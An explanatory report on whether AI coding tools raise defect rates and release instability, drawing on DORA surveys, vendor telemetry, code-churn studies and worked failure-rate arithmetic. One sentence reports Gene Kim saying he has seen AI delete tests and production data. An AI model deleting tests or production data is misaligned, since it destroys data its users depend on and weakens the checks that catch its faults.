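# Field evidence on defect rates and delivery stability after adopting AI coding tools

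## How defects and delivery stability are measured

AI coding tools are programs built on large language models that write, complete or edit source code. In mid-2025, 90% of the nearly 5,000 technology workers surveyed for DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) used AI at work. DORA is a Google Cloud research program that surveys software teams every year. Since 2024, survey teams, software companies and academic researchers have studied whether real projects have more defects (faults in code that make it behave wrongly, also called bugs) and whether new releases break more often after developers adopt these tools. Their findings conflict, partly because they measure quality differently. One study counts customers' bug reports, while another counts lines that developers rewrote within two weeks.

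### From the editor to production

A defect can be found at many points between when a developer writes code and when a customer uses it, and any one measure detects defects at only some of those points. Code moves through this process in changes. A change is a set of edits to a codebase that a developer submits together for checking and merging. GitHub, a code-hosting site, calls this a pull request. Google has described its own process in detail. Smaller companies skip some steps, but most follow roughly the same order.

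At Google Cloud, a major change begins with a design document that senior engineers must approve before any code is written. Finding a flaw in the plan at this stage wastes the least work. The developer then writes the code along with unit tests, which check one small piece alone, and integration tests, which run several pieces together. Misspelled names and mismatched data types usually show up within seconds at this stage.

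Automated checks are the tests, builds and code scanners that run on a change without human judgment. Tests catch departures from behavior that someone has specified. Static analysis inspects code without running it and flags patterns that have caused trouble before. Dynamic analysis runs the program to find faults that appear only while it runs, such as memory errors or two parts of the program accessing the same data at once. Fuzzing feeds the program random inputs to trigger unforeseen crashes. An engineer at Google Cloud cannot merge a change while one of its tests fails.

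Then a colleague who knows that part of the codebase reads the change alongside the test results. The reviewer can catch mistakes that no test covers, such as solving the wrong problem or forgetting a case in both the code and the tests. After approval, the change goes through the tests again and merges into the shared codebase.

Testing continues after a change is merged, because the checks before merging cannot be complete. Tannenbaum explains in *Continuous Integration* that running every test on every change would keep engineers waiting too long, so Google runs fast, reliable tests before the merge and slower ones after it, and accepts that it will have to undo some changes. Two changes that each work alone can also conflict once both are merged, which happens most days at Google's size. Larger tests follow in staging, an imitation of the live environment, where teams simulate heavy load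 and broken hardware. Teams should test configuration there as well as code, since Tannenbaum says simple configuration mistakes cause a large share of production bugs.

Production is the live system that users rely on. According to Google's *Canarying Releases*, a version new to production has typically never processed real-world inputs. Careful teams therefore send it first to a small share of traffic, the "canary," and compare that share with the rest. Google Cloud's release system pauses or reverses the release if health signals worsen. A full release usually takes a week.

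An escaped defect is one that passes every check before release and turns up in production. People first notice it through a canary comparison, a monitoring alert, or a complaint. The slowest form of feedback on Tannenbaum's list is a bug or outage report from outside users or the press. Some escaped defects stay hidden for months because only particular circumstances trigger them, so Google Cloud keeps monitoring after a release is complete. Monitoring error rates and response times still misses some defects. For example, a billing program that promptly returns the wrong amount appears to work until a customer checks the invoice.

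### What each count leaves out

Bug reports closely reflect what users experience, but they depend on someone recognizing a fault and reporting it. A product with twice as many users will probably get more reports for the same code. Results also depend on whether bugs are counted per developer or per change, because when each developer merges many more changes, bugs per developer can rise while bugs per change fall.

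Incidents are disruptions of a live service serious enough for a company to log and investigate. Google Cloud declares an external incident when a change disrupts outside customers. Each company sets its own threshold and can change it. Incidents are also rare, so small differences are hard to tell from chance. Some have nothing to do with new code, such as when a data center loses power.

Code churn is the share of newly written code that developers rewrite or delete soon afterwards. Anyone with access to a project's history can compute it without waiting for user complaints, but there is no standard definition. GitClear (2024), a code-analytics company, counts lines that developers revert or update less than two weeks after writing them. minware's *Code Churn* measures from merging instead, using windows of one day and 14 days. Axify, another vendor, uses 21 days and calls the figure a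 practical heuristic. If a developer saves a line on Monday and rewrites it on Wednesday, before merging, GitClear counts it as churn but minware does not.

Churn also doesn't distinguish repairs from improvements. Axify lists coding mistakes, misunderstood requirements and design flaws among the causes of churn. A developer who merges a rough version early and polishes it over the following week also produces churn, and that may be a good way to work. A defect that nobody finds for three months adds nothing to churn during that time.

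Static-analysis tools apply the same rules to every line of code, whether a person or an AI tool wrote it. But their warnings only predict defects. They flag plenty of code that runs correctly and can miss code that computes the wrong result. The number of warnings also grows with the amount of code and the number of rules enabled, so a total means little without both figures.

### DORA's delivery measures

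Much of the debate uses DORA's terms. Delivery throughput is how fast and how often changes reach production, and delivery stability is how rarely releases fail or need unplanned repair. DORA regrouped the measures behind these two scores in 2024, so comparisons across that year have to account for the change.

| Measure | Group from 2015 | Group since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment frequency: how often a team releases | Throughput | Throughput |
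| Change lead time: from committing code to running it in production | Throughput | Throughput |
| Recovery time: how long service takes to return after a failure | Stability | Throughput |
| Change failure rate: share of releases that cause a failure needing prompt repair | Stability | Stability |
| Rework rate: share of releases that were unplanned and fixed a problem in production | (new in 2024) | Stability |

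In DORA's first study, in 2014, change failure rate did not correlate well enough with the other three metrics to form a single score with them (Harvey, 2026, *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics*). DORA's researchers suspected that it was a proxy for repair work, because a failed release usually forces the team to make another one. For DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2024), they added a question about that repair work, and the answers correlated closely enough with change failure rate to combine the two into one reliable score. DORA moved recovery time to throughput, where it now counts as the speed of one more kind of update. In 2023, DORA had already narrowed recovery time to failures caused by a release, which excluded things like data center outages. Stability scores from before 2024 therefore measure something different from later ones, which no longer give a team that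 breaks production every week any credit for repairing it within minutes.

In 2025 DORA measured change failure rate by asking what percentage of changes to production degrade service and then require a remedy, such as a quick patch or a return to the previous version. It measured rework rate by asking what percentage of deployments in the last six months were unplanned and addressed a "user-facing bug." Rework can be higher because one bad release can need several repairs, and fixing an old defect counts as rework even if no recent release failed. In its commentary *DORA 2025* (2025), the industry analyst firm RedMonk expects the rework rate to be higher for most teams. The 2025 answers are consistent with this, as 38% of respondents reported a change failure rate above 16% and 47% reported a rework rate above 16%.

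Neither measure is a count of escaped defects. Both exclude bugs that the team fixes in its next scheduled release and bugs that nobody has noticed. They also exclude faults that the checks stop before production, because DORA regards a blocked change as proof that the process works. DORA's 2025 report scores *instability*, so a higher value there is worse.

Both measures are also shares of releases, so they depend on batch size, the amount of code in one change or release. Suppose every change has an independent 2% chance of causing a failure. A team that releases changes one at a time will see 2% of its releases fail, while a team that bundles ten into each release will see about 18% fail (1 − 0.98¹⁰), even though the code is of the same quality. *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics* (Harvey) generally recommends small batches, partly because a small change is easier to recover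 from. Harvey also warns against comparing unlike applications, such as a mobile app and a mainframe system, and against turning the measures into targets. If the failure rate were a target, a team could lower it by adding harmless releases.

### Four study designs

Surveys reach many companies cheaply and can cover matters that no log records. But they collect developers' judgments, and RedMonk questions whether developers are in a position to assess their product or team accurately. A larger problem is that surveys make it hard to establish cause. People who use AI heavily may differ from light users in many other ways, and any of those differences could produce a correlation. DORA gives the example of ice cream and shark attacks, which both increase in hot weather. Its analysts adjust for traits of the respondent, the company and the software, but they can only adjust for what they measured,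 and they acknowledge that a survey taken at one moment does not show whether AI use came before the problems. They also relate one person's AI use to the performance of a whole application, assuming that heavy users tend to work in teams of heavy users.

Telemetry, the data that development tools record automatically, is plentiful and doesn't depend on memory or opinion. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) drew on more than 22 million automated check runs from August 2026 and reported that success rates on CircleCI customers' main codebases had recovered from a five-year low. CircleCI sells such checking and publishes the Confident Commit newsletter. A failed check is a defect that was caught, so the success rate is a poor measure of the defects that got through. A trend in telemetry also has no built-in comparison to separate the effects of staff,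 products and tools, which all change over the same months.

Studies of public code also have trouble identifying which changes involved AI. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) cites a count by the RedMonk analyst Stephen O'Grady, who searched fifteen large open-source projects for two kinds of declared AI involvement and found it in under 1% of commits (saved sets of edits) in the first half of 2026. A wider search for four kinds of signal across 5,682 repositories found 4.13% in the same months. The two searches covered different sets of projects as well as different signals, so the search method may not explain the whole gap. Both figures include only AI use that developers declared. Undeclared AI work is counted as human, which tends to shrink any measured difference between AI and human changes.

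Difference-in-differences adds the comparison that a bare trend lacks. Researchers take teams that adopted a tool and similar teams that did not, and compute:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (non-adopters after − non-adopters before)

If adopters go from 10 bugs per 100 changes to 14, while the others go from 10 to 12, the estimated effect is 4 − 2, or 2 extra bugs per 100 changes. This method removes the effect of lasting differences between the groups and of anything that affected both equally. It assumes that adopters would have followed the same trend as the others if they hadn't adopted. Researchers can check whether the groups had similar trends before adoption, which would support the assumption but not prove it. If teams tend to adopt AI just as they begin a rushed rewrite, the estimated effect of the tool will include bugs caused by the rewrite.

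A randomized trial assigns the tool to developers or tasks by chance. With enough of them, the groups are otherwise alike on average, so a difference too large to be luck can be attributed to the tool. Trials give the best evidence of cause, but they are poorly suited to measuring escaped defects, which are rare and slow to appear. If one change in a hundred causes an incident, a trial with 200 changes in each group would have about two incidents per group on average, far too few to detect even a doubling. Speed is much easier to measure. The results also may not hold for other developers, tasks or tools, and the tool tested may be out of date by the time the researchers publish.

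### Three generations of tool

Code completion, the oldest generation, suggests the next words or lines as the developer types. Chat in the editor turns a request in ordinary language into a function, a file or a set of edits. A coding agent edits the codebase, runs the tests and submits changes largely by itself. The generations differ in when a person first reads the code. Developers read completions as they type, a line or so at a time, and read chat output when deciding whether to accept a block. People may not read an agent's code until review, after it has passed the automated checks.

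DORA's respondents in 2024 mostly used chatbots (78%) and tools inside their editors (73%). In DORA's next survey, conducted in June and July 2025, 61% of respondents had never used AI in agent mode. Field results from 2024 and the first half of 2025 therefore mainly describe completion and chat, and are weak evidence about changes that an agent wrote entirely. Usage has changed quickly since then. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* found that the share of commits with declared AI involvement in the repositories it tracked rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026.

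## Three readings of the evidence

People who study AI coding tools disagree about what the evidence shows. Some think AI-assisted code is worse than code people write unaided. Others think the code is about as good as before, but developers now produce more of it, in larger changes, than testing, review and release can handle. A third group replies that nobody has yet shown lasting harm. Several of the people below accept parts of more than one position.

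### AI-assisted code is worse

Faros's *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) makes this case most bluntly. Faros sells software that measures engineering teams, and its March 2026 analysis covers two years of telemetry from 22,000 developers. It concludes that AI tools produce a lot of code, but not production-ready code. Bugs per developer and incidents per change both rose as teams used more AI. Faros argues that more reviewers, more testing and faster incident response only treat the symptoms, and that companies have to fix the problem at the point where AI generates the code.

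Faros supports this by comparing organizations with strong and weak testing and release practices. If weak practices were to blame, organizations with strong ones should not have declined, but Faros found that they declined like the rest. This doesn't quite prove that the code is at fault, because a good review process can also fail when too much code arrives at once. Faros describes this happening, with 31% more changes merging without any review, and attributes the decline to the amount of code as well as its quality.

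One plausible reason the code might be worse is that a language model writes code that resembles the code it learned from, so its mistakes tend to look right. DORA, which does not share Faros's view, describes developers having to assess "code that looks remarkably similar to correct code." For example, a function that fails only on February 29 can pass both the tests and a reviewer's reading.

Duplication is another reason. GitClear's 2025 report covered 211 million lines of code changed from 2020 to 2024. According to a summary by NineTwoThree, developers had for the first time pasted code more often than they refactored it, meaning reorganized existing code without changing what it does. According to the blogger Igor Maric, this leads to defects because a developer who knows a project reuses the function that already does the job, while an AI tool that lacks that context writes another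 one. If a shop's checkout page and its invoices each contain their own discount calculation, for example, fixing a mistake in only the checkout's copy leaves the invoices wrong. Such harm can take months to appear, so a study that stops soon after adoption would miss much of it. Coding agents can search a project before writing code, which might reduce the problem if they reuse what they find.

Repository studies also suggest that AI tools lower code quality. In *AI Is still making code worse*, Rob Bowley discusses a Carnegie Mellon study that followed open-source projects using Cursor, an AI code editor, up to mid-2025. Bowley, who had previously written about GitClear's 2024 data, concluded that quality had not recovered as the tools matured. In February 2026, Agile Pain Relief's *AI-Generated Code Quality and the Challenges we all face* drew a similar conclusion from five academic and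 vendor studies, which found more issues in AI-assisted changes, more technical debt (shortcuts that make later work harder) and more complex code. All of these could lead to production failures, but none is a count of them.

### The code is no worse, but there is more of it

This position began as an attempt to explain an unexpected result in the survey for DORA (2024). People who used more AI reported better code, better documentation and faster reviews. DORA's earlier research had linked such improvements to better delivery, but this time delivery stability was lower. Past DORA surveys had also linked larger changes to instability, and DORA suggested that changes had probably grown because AI lets people write much more code in the same time. This was a hypothesis, and DORA had not measured whether AI users' changes were larger.

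That October, Laura Tacho presented DORA's guess as something closer to a finding in *2024 DORA report summary*. She wrote that AI introduces risk, "but not because of garbage code," and attributed the decline to larger batches.

DORA also raised two possibilities that favor the critics of AI code. Faster reviews might mean people trusted AI too much. People might also be rating their code more highly because AI helps them understand poor code, in which case their standards had dropped and the code had not improved. The survey measured satisfaction with code quality, so it can't rule this out.

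Later testimony fits the hypothesis better. In a conference chat archived by IT Revolution (2025), Ian Eslick of the financial company SoFi wrote that the number of changes at SoFi was roughly constant but they were getting larger, and that more AI use went with larger changes. Steve Yegge, a veteran engineer who promotes AI coding, agreed in the same chat that AI users feel an urge to ship more at a time, and said he needed more and more restraint to resist it. Faros also found larger changes. In the tenth of its data that covers releases, teams also released less often, so each release probably contained more code.

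Spotify faces the same pressure, though its changes are not necessarily larger. Its developers more than doubled the number of changes they merged each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Tyson Singer, who heads technology and platforms at the company, denied in *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* (September 2026) that AI-assisted code is inherently lower in quality. He says the quality of Spotify's mobile app has risen and fallen for over a decade. Teams rush out features, problems build up, and the company then moves people onto repairs and adds new measures of quality. AI has made this cycle faster, so gaps in the measures show up sooner. This is one executive's judgment about his own company, but he watched the cycle for years before AI arrived.

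### Why larger releases fail more often

As the earlier example of bundled changes showed, larger releases fail more often even when the code is equally good. A calculation by line, again with invented figures, adds what happens when a team also writes more code or worse code. Suppose every line of code has a 0.1% chance of containing a fault that breaks a release. Suppose also that faults are independent, so a fault in one line makes a fault in another neither more nor less likely. A release of *n* lines then fails with this probability:

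1 − 0.999ⁿ

A 50-line release fails 4.9% of the time and a 100-line release fails 9.5% of the time, even though the code is no worse per line. The table applies the same formula to a team's output over a year.

| Invented case | Lines per year | Lines per release | Fault chance per line | Releases that fail | Failed releases per year | Faults per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 50 | 0.1% | 4.9% | about 10 | 10 |
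| Same code, larger releases | 10,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% | about 10 | 10 |
| Twice the code, same-size releases | 20,000 | 50 | 0.1% | 4.9% | about 20 | 20 |
| Twice the code, larger releases | 20,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% | about 19 | 20 |
| Same amount of code, but worse | 10,000 | 50 | 0.2% | 9.5% | about 19 | 20 |

Bundling the same code into larger releases nearly doubles the failure rate, but users encounter the same number of faults. They are worse off only when the team writes more code or worse code. The last two rows have indistinguishable failure rates and numbers of failed releases, so DORA's change failure rate does not distinguish a team that ships twice as much equally good code in larger releases from a team whose code has become twice as faulty.

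Real faults are not independent. One misunderstanding can cause faults in thirty lines of the same change, so a given number of faulty lines may break fewer releases than the formula predicts. Other faults arise when two pieces of code conflict, and the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the code does. Doubling the code from 50 lines to 100 raises the number of pairs of lines from 1,225 to 4,950.

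DORA suspects that AI users have more unstable releases partly because large batches are harder to review. If reviewers miss more in a 100-line change, and the chance of a fault getting through rises from 0.1% to 0.15% per line, the failure rate rises from 9.5% to 13.9%. The software's users would then meet more faults from the same amount of code, even if the author made no more mistakes.

Size alone still cannot explain the rise in incidents that Faros found. The average change in its data grew by about half, which in this model would raise incidents per change by at most about half. Instead, incidents per change more than tripled. The rest of the increase must come from something else, such as worse code, skipped reviews or causes unrelated to AI.

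### AI as an amplifier

DORA's 2025 report built a broader theory on these ideas. It describes AI as an amplifier that magnifies the strengths of well-run organizations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, warned in *AI is an Amplifier* (2026), a talk he gave in London in March, that producing more code without also scaling feedback and approvals can make matters worse. According to jedi.be's *Unlearning, Experimentation and Engineering Rigor in an Agentic World* (2026), he has also given the example of slow code review, which becomes even more painful with AI for teams that already suffer from it.

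Eirini Kalliamvakou of GitHub explains the reasoning in a chapter of DORA's 2025 report. The slowest step in a process limits how much the whole process delivers. If developers write code faster but the same people review and test it, the extra code waits in a queue or gets less attention. In the foreword, the software author Gene Kim gives an example from a trial of AI tools at Adidas. Teams that had fast feedback and could change their software independently reported productivity gains of 20% to 30%. Teams whose work was tied to the company's central business system saw little or no benefit. The example doesn't include defect rates.

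In *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), an episode of the software podcast DevOps Paradox, Viktor Farcic describes another way that AI could amplify a team's habits. An agent reads the existing code and produces more of the same. If a project is full of flaky tests, which pass or fail unpredictably, the agent will write more of them. On this account, the code can be worse with AI because the agent repeats flaws that the team's code already had.

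DORA tested its theory by looking for practices that change how AI use relates to other outcomes. Seven of its 15 candidates, which came partly from 78 interviews, passed, including small batches, strong version control and a clear policy on AI. Among teams that worked in small batches, AI use was associated with a larger gain in product performance and less friction at work, but a slightly smaller gain in personal effectiveness. Among teams that paid little attention to users' needs, AI use was associated with lower team performance, which is the clearest sign in the data of AI making a weak team worse.

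But DORA's model of these seven practices does not include delivery instability as an outcome. The survey supports the claim that good practices increase the benefits of AI, but it is an inference that they also limit the damage to stability. DORA also found that better internal platforms, the shared tools a company's developers build on, were associated with slightly more instability, and it acknowledges that established good practices may no longer be enough.

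Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* accepts that DORA's seven practices help companies benefit from AI, but finds no evidence that mature companies avoid the decline in quality. Faros attributes its disagreement with DORA to method, since surveys record how developers feel while telemetry records what their systems produce. That explanation is too simple, because DORA's survey also found more instability among heavier AI users. If Faros is right about mature companies, the amplifier theory is wrong about stability. The argument about volume would still stand, because even a well-run company may have built its checks for the amount of code that people used to write.

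### Nobody has shown lasting harm

To show harm convincingly, a study would need to count real failures, compare adopters with similar teams that did not adopt, and cover tools that people still use. None of the studies above does all three. The Carnegie Mellon study has a comparison group, but it measured properties of code rather than failures, and it ended in mid-2025. DORA's survey covers failures in production, but only at one point in time. Faros counts incidents, but it compares each team's quarters of lowest AI use with its quarters of highest use, so its results also reflect everything else that changed between those quarters.

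DORA and Faros both concede that they are unsure of the causes behind their findings. In its 2025 report, DORA largely stopped describing AI's "effects" and wrote of comparisons between people, because it did not want to suggest falsely that it understood the causes, though its summary still said that AI increases instability. Faros found a huge rise in the ratio of deleted lines to added ones. It says that developers might be replacing poor AI code, clearing out old systems, or improving their work sooner than they used to, and that its data fit all three explanations.

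Gene Kim, who co-wrote a book promoting AI coding, is the most prominent doubter of the early results. He called DORA's 2024 findings an "anomaly" and a mystery to solve, since he had seen AI delete tests and production data but had also seen it greatly improve results. He attributes the harm to lack of practice, comparing it to someone who has only ever walked at four miles an hour crashing a car at fifty. He argues that engineers who write code much faster need faster feedback to stay in control. His explanation shares much with the amplifier theory, but it also implies that the harm should fade as people learn.

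Some company data show little harm on average. *AI's impact on quality*, by the measurement company DX, reports an average reduction of just 0.11% in change failure rate, with wide variation between companies. An average so close to zero may mean that AI does nothing to failure rates, or that it helps some companies about as much as it hurts others, as the amplifier theory would predict. Confident Commit reports that teams had trouble with oversized changes and broken builds at the start of 2026, and that many of these problems had eased nine months later. However, its data come from automated checks, which are weak evidence about defects in production.

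Skeptics also point out that many of these figures come from companies with something to sell. Faros and GitClear sell measurement to managers who may be worried about AI code. But DX also sells measurement and found almost no average change, and Google and GitHub, whose employees developed much of the amplifier theory, sell AI coding tools. These commercial interests are a good reason to examine each company's methods, but they don't all favor the same conclusion.

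The age of the evidence is a stronger objection. GitClear's 2025 report stops at the end of 2024, and the Carnegie Mellon data were more than a year old by late 2026. Faros has newer figures and describes the rise in bugs between its 2025 and 2026 reports as an acceleration. But it warns in the 2026 report that the two datasets differ in size, period and composition, and it does not claim to show precise year-over-year trends. Agents that started work on their own opened fewer than 1% of the changes in that report. The tools keep changing, however, so skeptics could always raise this objection. DORA also found a link between AI use and instability in both its 2024 and 2025 surveys, while the link with throughput changed from negative to positive.

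### Questions that divide the readings

The most basic question is whether the defect rate rises or only the number of defects. If AI-assisted code is worse, it should contain more defects per line, even in small, carefully reviewed changes. If volume is the problem, defects per line should be about the same when the code is written, while defects per developer rise. Many published figures cannot settle this because they count defects per developer or failures per release. A better test would compare changes of similar size and difficulty, written with and without AI, that went through the same review.

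Other changes may coincide with the adoption of AI, and some effects are hard to classify as caused by AI or not, even in principle. One developer told DORA that stakeholders now expected more work in less time and that leaders had set a hard deadline. If managers shorten schedules because they expect AI to save time, the resulting defects are a consequence of adopting AI, even if the code the tool writes is perfect. A trial that gives some developers the tool but leaves everyone's deadlines unchanged would miss those defects.

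The readings also differ on whether the effect lasts. If Kim's account is right, problems should shrink with practice. If duplicated code is the cause, they should grow, because copies accumulate and each one makes later repairs harder. If the cause is the strain of a higher volume of code, problems should last until a company expands its checks to match its output. According to DevOps Paradox, DORA's May 2026 report on returns from AI describes a dip in productivity over the first one to three months and then a recovery, but defects may not follow the same course.

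Finally, people disagree about where faults slip through, and therefore about what to fix. Faros wants better code before anyone reviews it. DORA's batch-size argument points to review, where teams already report pressure, according to *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026), which covers a study by the toolmaker JetBrains. Singer describes a problem that both remedies may miss, in which each release looks healthy by itself but small regressions (things that work slightly worse than before) accumulate over many releases or affect only particular phones. Doubling the number of reviewers would do little about such a slowdown, because it isn't visible in any single change.

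## Delivery stability in the DORA surveys

Much of this debate started with DORA's 2024 estimate that a 25% increase in AI adoption went with a 7.2% decrease in delivery stability and a 1.5% decrease in throughput. DORA's measures of adoption and stability do not support the conclusion that about seven more releases in every hundred fail when a company adopts AI.

### Who answered in 2024, and what DORA asked

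Nearly 3,000 people answered the DORA survey in early 2024. Some accounts give a much larger number, such as the over 39,000 professionals in InfoQ's *2024 Accelerate State of DevOps Report Shows Pros and Cons of AI* (2024), but that is the total for all of DORA's surveys over a decade. DORA also split its respondents at random into three groups and asked each group more about one topic (AI, the workplace or internal platforms), so some of the AI estimates may rest on fewer than 3,000 people.

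The respondents came from 104 countries. Developers made up 29% of them, managers 23% and senior executives 9%. DORA recruited them through blog posts, email and social media, and used a survey panel to reach groups that would otherwise be scarce in the sample. It found no major discrepancies between its sample and Stack Overflow's 2023 survey of over 90,000 developers. This similarity offers some reassurance about who took part, but people who follow DORA's work may still run their releases differently from others.

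DORA measured how much people relied on AI rather than how often they used it, because someone might review code only a few times a month and still consider it critical work. According to DORA's *Survey Questions* for 2024, respondents rated their reliance over the previous three months, both in general and for each of twelve tasks. Using factor analysis, which identifies answers that rise and fall together, DORA found that the general rating moved with the ratings for six tasks: writing code, summarizing information, explaining code, optimizing code, writing documentation and writing tests. DORA combined these seven ratings into one adoption score. A 25% increase in adoption therefore means that the score is a quarter higher, such as 5 instead of 4 on a ten-point scale, not that 25% more of the staff use AI.

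DORA measured stability with the same two questions as in 2025, about failed changes and unplanned bug fixes. Respondents entered a percentage for the main application they worked on. The question on bug fixes covered six months, while the questions on AI covered only three, so some of the reported bug fixes could predate the AI use that DORA compared them with.

### What a 7.2% decrease means

DORA combined the two percentages into a stability score, and the 7.2% decrease is in that score. Suppose the score runs from 0 to 10 and a typical team gets a 7. A 7.2% decrease would put a similar team with more AI use at about 6.5 (7 × 0.928). To convert that half-point drop into failed releases, a reader would need to know how DORA calculated the score from the two percentages.

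DORA did not estimate a 7.2% increase in the share of releases that fail, either in percentage points or in relative terms, though its figure is easy to misread in both ways. If 10% of a team's releases fail, an increase of 7.2 percentage points would bring its failure rate to 17.2%, while a relative increase of 7.2% would bring it to 10.7%.

A percentage change in a score also depends on where the scale starts. If the invented scale ran from 1 to 11, the typical team would score 8, and the same half-point decrease would be only 6.3%. Reversing the scale makes a bigger difference. On the 0-to-10 scale, a team with a 7 for stability has a 3 for instability, and if its stability falls to 6.5, its instability rises by about 17%. DORA overlooked this in 2025 when it restated its earlier result as a 7.2% increase in instability.

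DORA also gave an 89% uncertainty interval for each estimate. Its analysts use Bayesian statistics, which combine prior assumptions (weak ones, in this case) with the data to work out how plausible each possible value is. They then draw thousands of values at random, favoring the more plausible ones, and report a range that contains 89% of them. If DORA's model is right, the true value has an 89% chance of lying in that range. The 89% level is arbitrary and comes from a textbook by Richard McElreath, who avoids the conventional 95% because it encourages readers to treat an interval as a pass-or-fail test.

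These intervals assume that the model and the answers are sound, so they don't account for respondents who consistently underestimate their failure rates, or for something outside the model that affects both AI use and stability. Even within the model, DORA was cautious about throughput, calling the effect small but "likely negative."

### Better code, less stable releases

The same 25% increase in adoption was associated with 3.4% better code quality, 3.1% faster code review, 1.3% faster approval, 1.8% lower code complexity and 7.5% better documentation. DORA had expected such improvements to make releases more stable.

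The wording of the questions explains part of the puzzle. DORA asked how satisfied people had been with the code behind their main application and how long a code review generally took, and neither question measures defects. A developer can be satisfied with tidy, well-documented code that charges some customers twice, and a reviewer can finish sooner by skimming a change. Much of the code people rated also probably predated their use of AI.

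Enthusiasm for AI could also have inflated the quality ratings. People who like AI may give more positive answers about everything, and so report better code and faster reviews even if AI has changed nothing. The same optimism should have led them to report fewer failures, but they reported more, so the stability finding is harder to attribute to enthusiasm than the code quality finding.

Besides larger changes, DORA had suggested two other causes for the drop in stability, which were too much trust in AI during review and more lenient judgments of code. Too much trust would explain why reviews got faster while releases became less stable. Nearly half of the respondents who reviewed code relied at least partly on AI to do so. One interviewee told DORA that companies did not worry about pasted AI code because they had "so many layers to check it." If developers rely on reviewers to catch faults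 and reviewers rely on AI, both can miss the same fault.

There is also evidence against this explanation. Reviews could also have sped up because the code became easier to read, as DORA pointed out, and 39% of respondents had little or no trust in AI-generated code. DORA's adoption score leaves out reliance on AI for code review, so the 7.2% estimate is not specific to people who review code with AI. The score does include reliance on AI for writing tests, so weaker tests are another possible cause. DORA did not ask how many faults reviewers catch with and without AI, which would test the explanation directly.

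It is difficult to test with a survey whether heavier AI users judge their code more leniently, because leniency would affect any rating they give. According to DORA's *Survey Questions* for 2025, respondents rated the quality of their code from "very low" to "very high" instead of saying how satisfied they were with it. Heavier AI users again gave better ratings. So the 2024 result probably didn't depend on the word "satisfied," but someone with lower standards would give higher ratings on either scale.

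In 2024, DORA linked AI use to lower stability, but it also found 14% lower stability and 8% lower throughput among people who used an internal developer platform. If companies with such platforms also encourage AI use, some of the instability that DORA linked to AI may come from the platforms, or from whatever led companies to build them. The simplified diagram of DORA's model shows no adjustment for platform use.

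### The 2025 survey

DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 people between June 13 and July 21, 2025. Heavier AI users again reported less stable releases, but this time they also reported higher throughput and better products. The year before, DORA had found no clear link between AI use and better products.

Most respondents (61%) had never used agent mode, and 17% used it at least once a day. The median AI user had 16 months of experience with AI tools at work.

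DORA reported its 2025 results in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores are spread around their average. Each estimate is the difference in an outcome associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in AI adoption. The chart's axis runs from −0.05 to 0.20, so no estimate is larger than about a fifth of a standard deviation. The chart appears to list the ten outcomes by size of estimate, and instability is second, after individual effectiveness.

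Effects of this size are small. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.10 would move an average team from the 50th percentile of instability to the 54th, and an effect of 0.20 would move it to the 58th. Nathen Harvey of DORA told the technology news site TechTarget that the year's gains were not huge but "decidedly an improvement." The increase in instability seems larger than most of those gains. Even when the average effect is small, some teams can have serious trouble while others have none.

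| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | Nearly 3,000 | Nearly 5,000 |
| Adoption score | Reliance on AI in general and for six tasks | Reliance on AI, trust in its output, and how often people use it when they face a problem |
| Failure questions | Share of changes that fail; share of releases that are unplanned bug fixes | The same |
| Code quality question | Satisfaction with the code | Rating from very low to very high |
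| Unit | Percentage change per 25% higher adoption | Standard deviations per standard deviation of adoption |
| Stability with more AI use | 7.2% lower | Lower |
| Throughput with more AI use | 1.5% lower | Higher |

Nobody can subtract one year's figure from the other to find out whether the problem grew. Let *b* be the number of points by which the outcome score changes when the adoption score rises by one point. For an average respondent, the two figures are then roughly:

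2024: 100 × *b* × 0.25 × (average adoption ÷ average stability)

2025: *b* × (standard deviation of adoption ÷ standard deviation of instability)

The same *b* gives different results depending on the averages and the spreads. The meaning of *b* also changes from year to year, because DORA built the adoption score from different questions and switched from scoring stability to scoring instability. Only the direction of the results can be compared across years, and only with some care.

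The 2025 adoption score includes trust, so someone who relies on AI but doubts its output scores lower than someone who relies on it equally and trusts it. Part of the link between adoption and instability might therefore come from trusting AI too readily, which would fit DORA's earlier worry about code review. The new score could also help explain the reversal in throughput, since people whose AI-assisted work goes smoothly have more reason to trust the tools. DORA itself attributes the reversal to better tools and another year of practice. It says its data are poorly suited to explaining why instability did not improve as well.

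The reversal casts some doubt on the idea that AI users' releases are less stable because their changes are larger. DORA's earlier research had found larger changes to be slower as well as less stable, so larger changes alone should have reduced throughput too, though faster coding may have more than offset the delay. In 2025, unlike in 2024, DORA asked respondents how many lines their latest commit changed and how many changes a typical release contained. Those answers could show whether heavier AI users make larger changes, and whether the link between AI use and instability disappears among people whose changes are the same size. But DORA's model of small batches and other good practices does not include instability.

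DORA found that unstable delivery went with worse products and more burnout, however much people used AI. It was testing a common defense of unstable releases, that teams that ship quickly can also repair their mistakes before they do much damage. If so, instability should do less harm to teams that use more AI, but DORA found no sign of this.

However, AI use does not rule out stable releases. Nearly 40% of the 2025 respondents belonged to two groups that DORA describes as doing well on both throughput and stability. Only 10% of all respondents did not use AI at work, so at least about 30% of the sample must have been AI users in those two groups.

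### Newer reports

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development*, published in April 2026, is a guide to estimating the financial return on AI tools. Its discussion of stability draws on the 2025 survey. According to InfoQ (2026), the guide refers to an "instability tax" and advises readers to treat its financial calculations as "a high-uncertainty estimate."

The guide mainly adds a prediction that productivity will dip and then recover. DORA calls this a J-curve and expects releases to also become less stable during the dip. People need time to learn the tools and to check generated code, and testing and approval have to expand to handle more changes. DORA says the depth and length of the dip are unpredictable.

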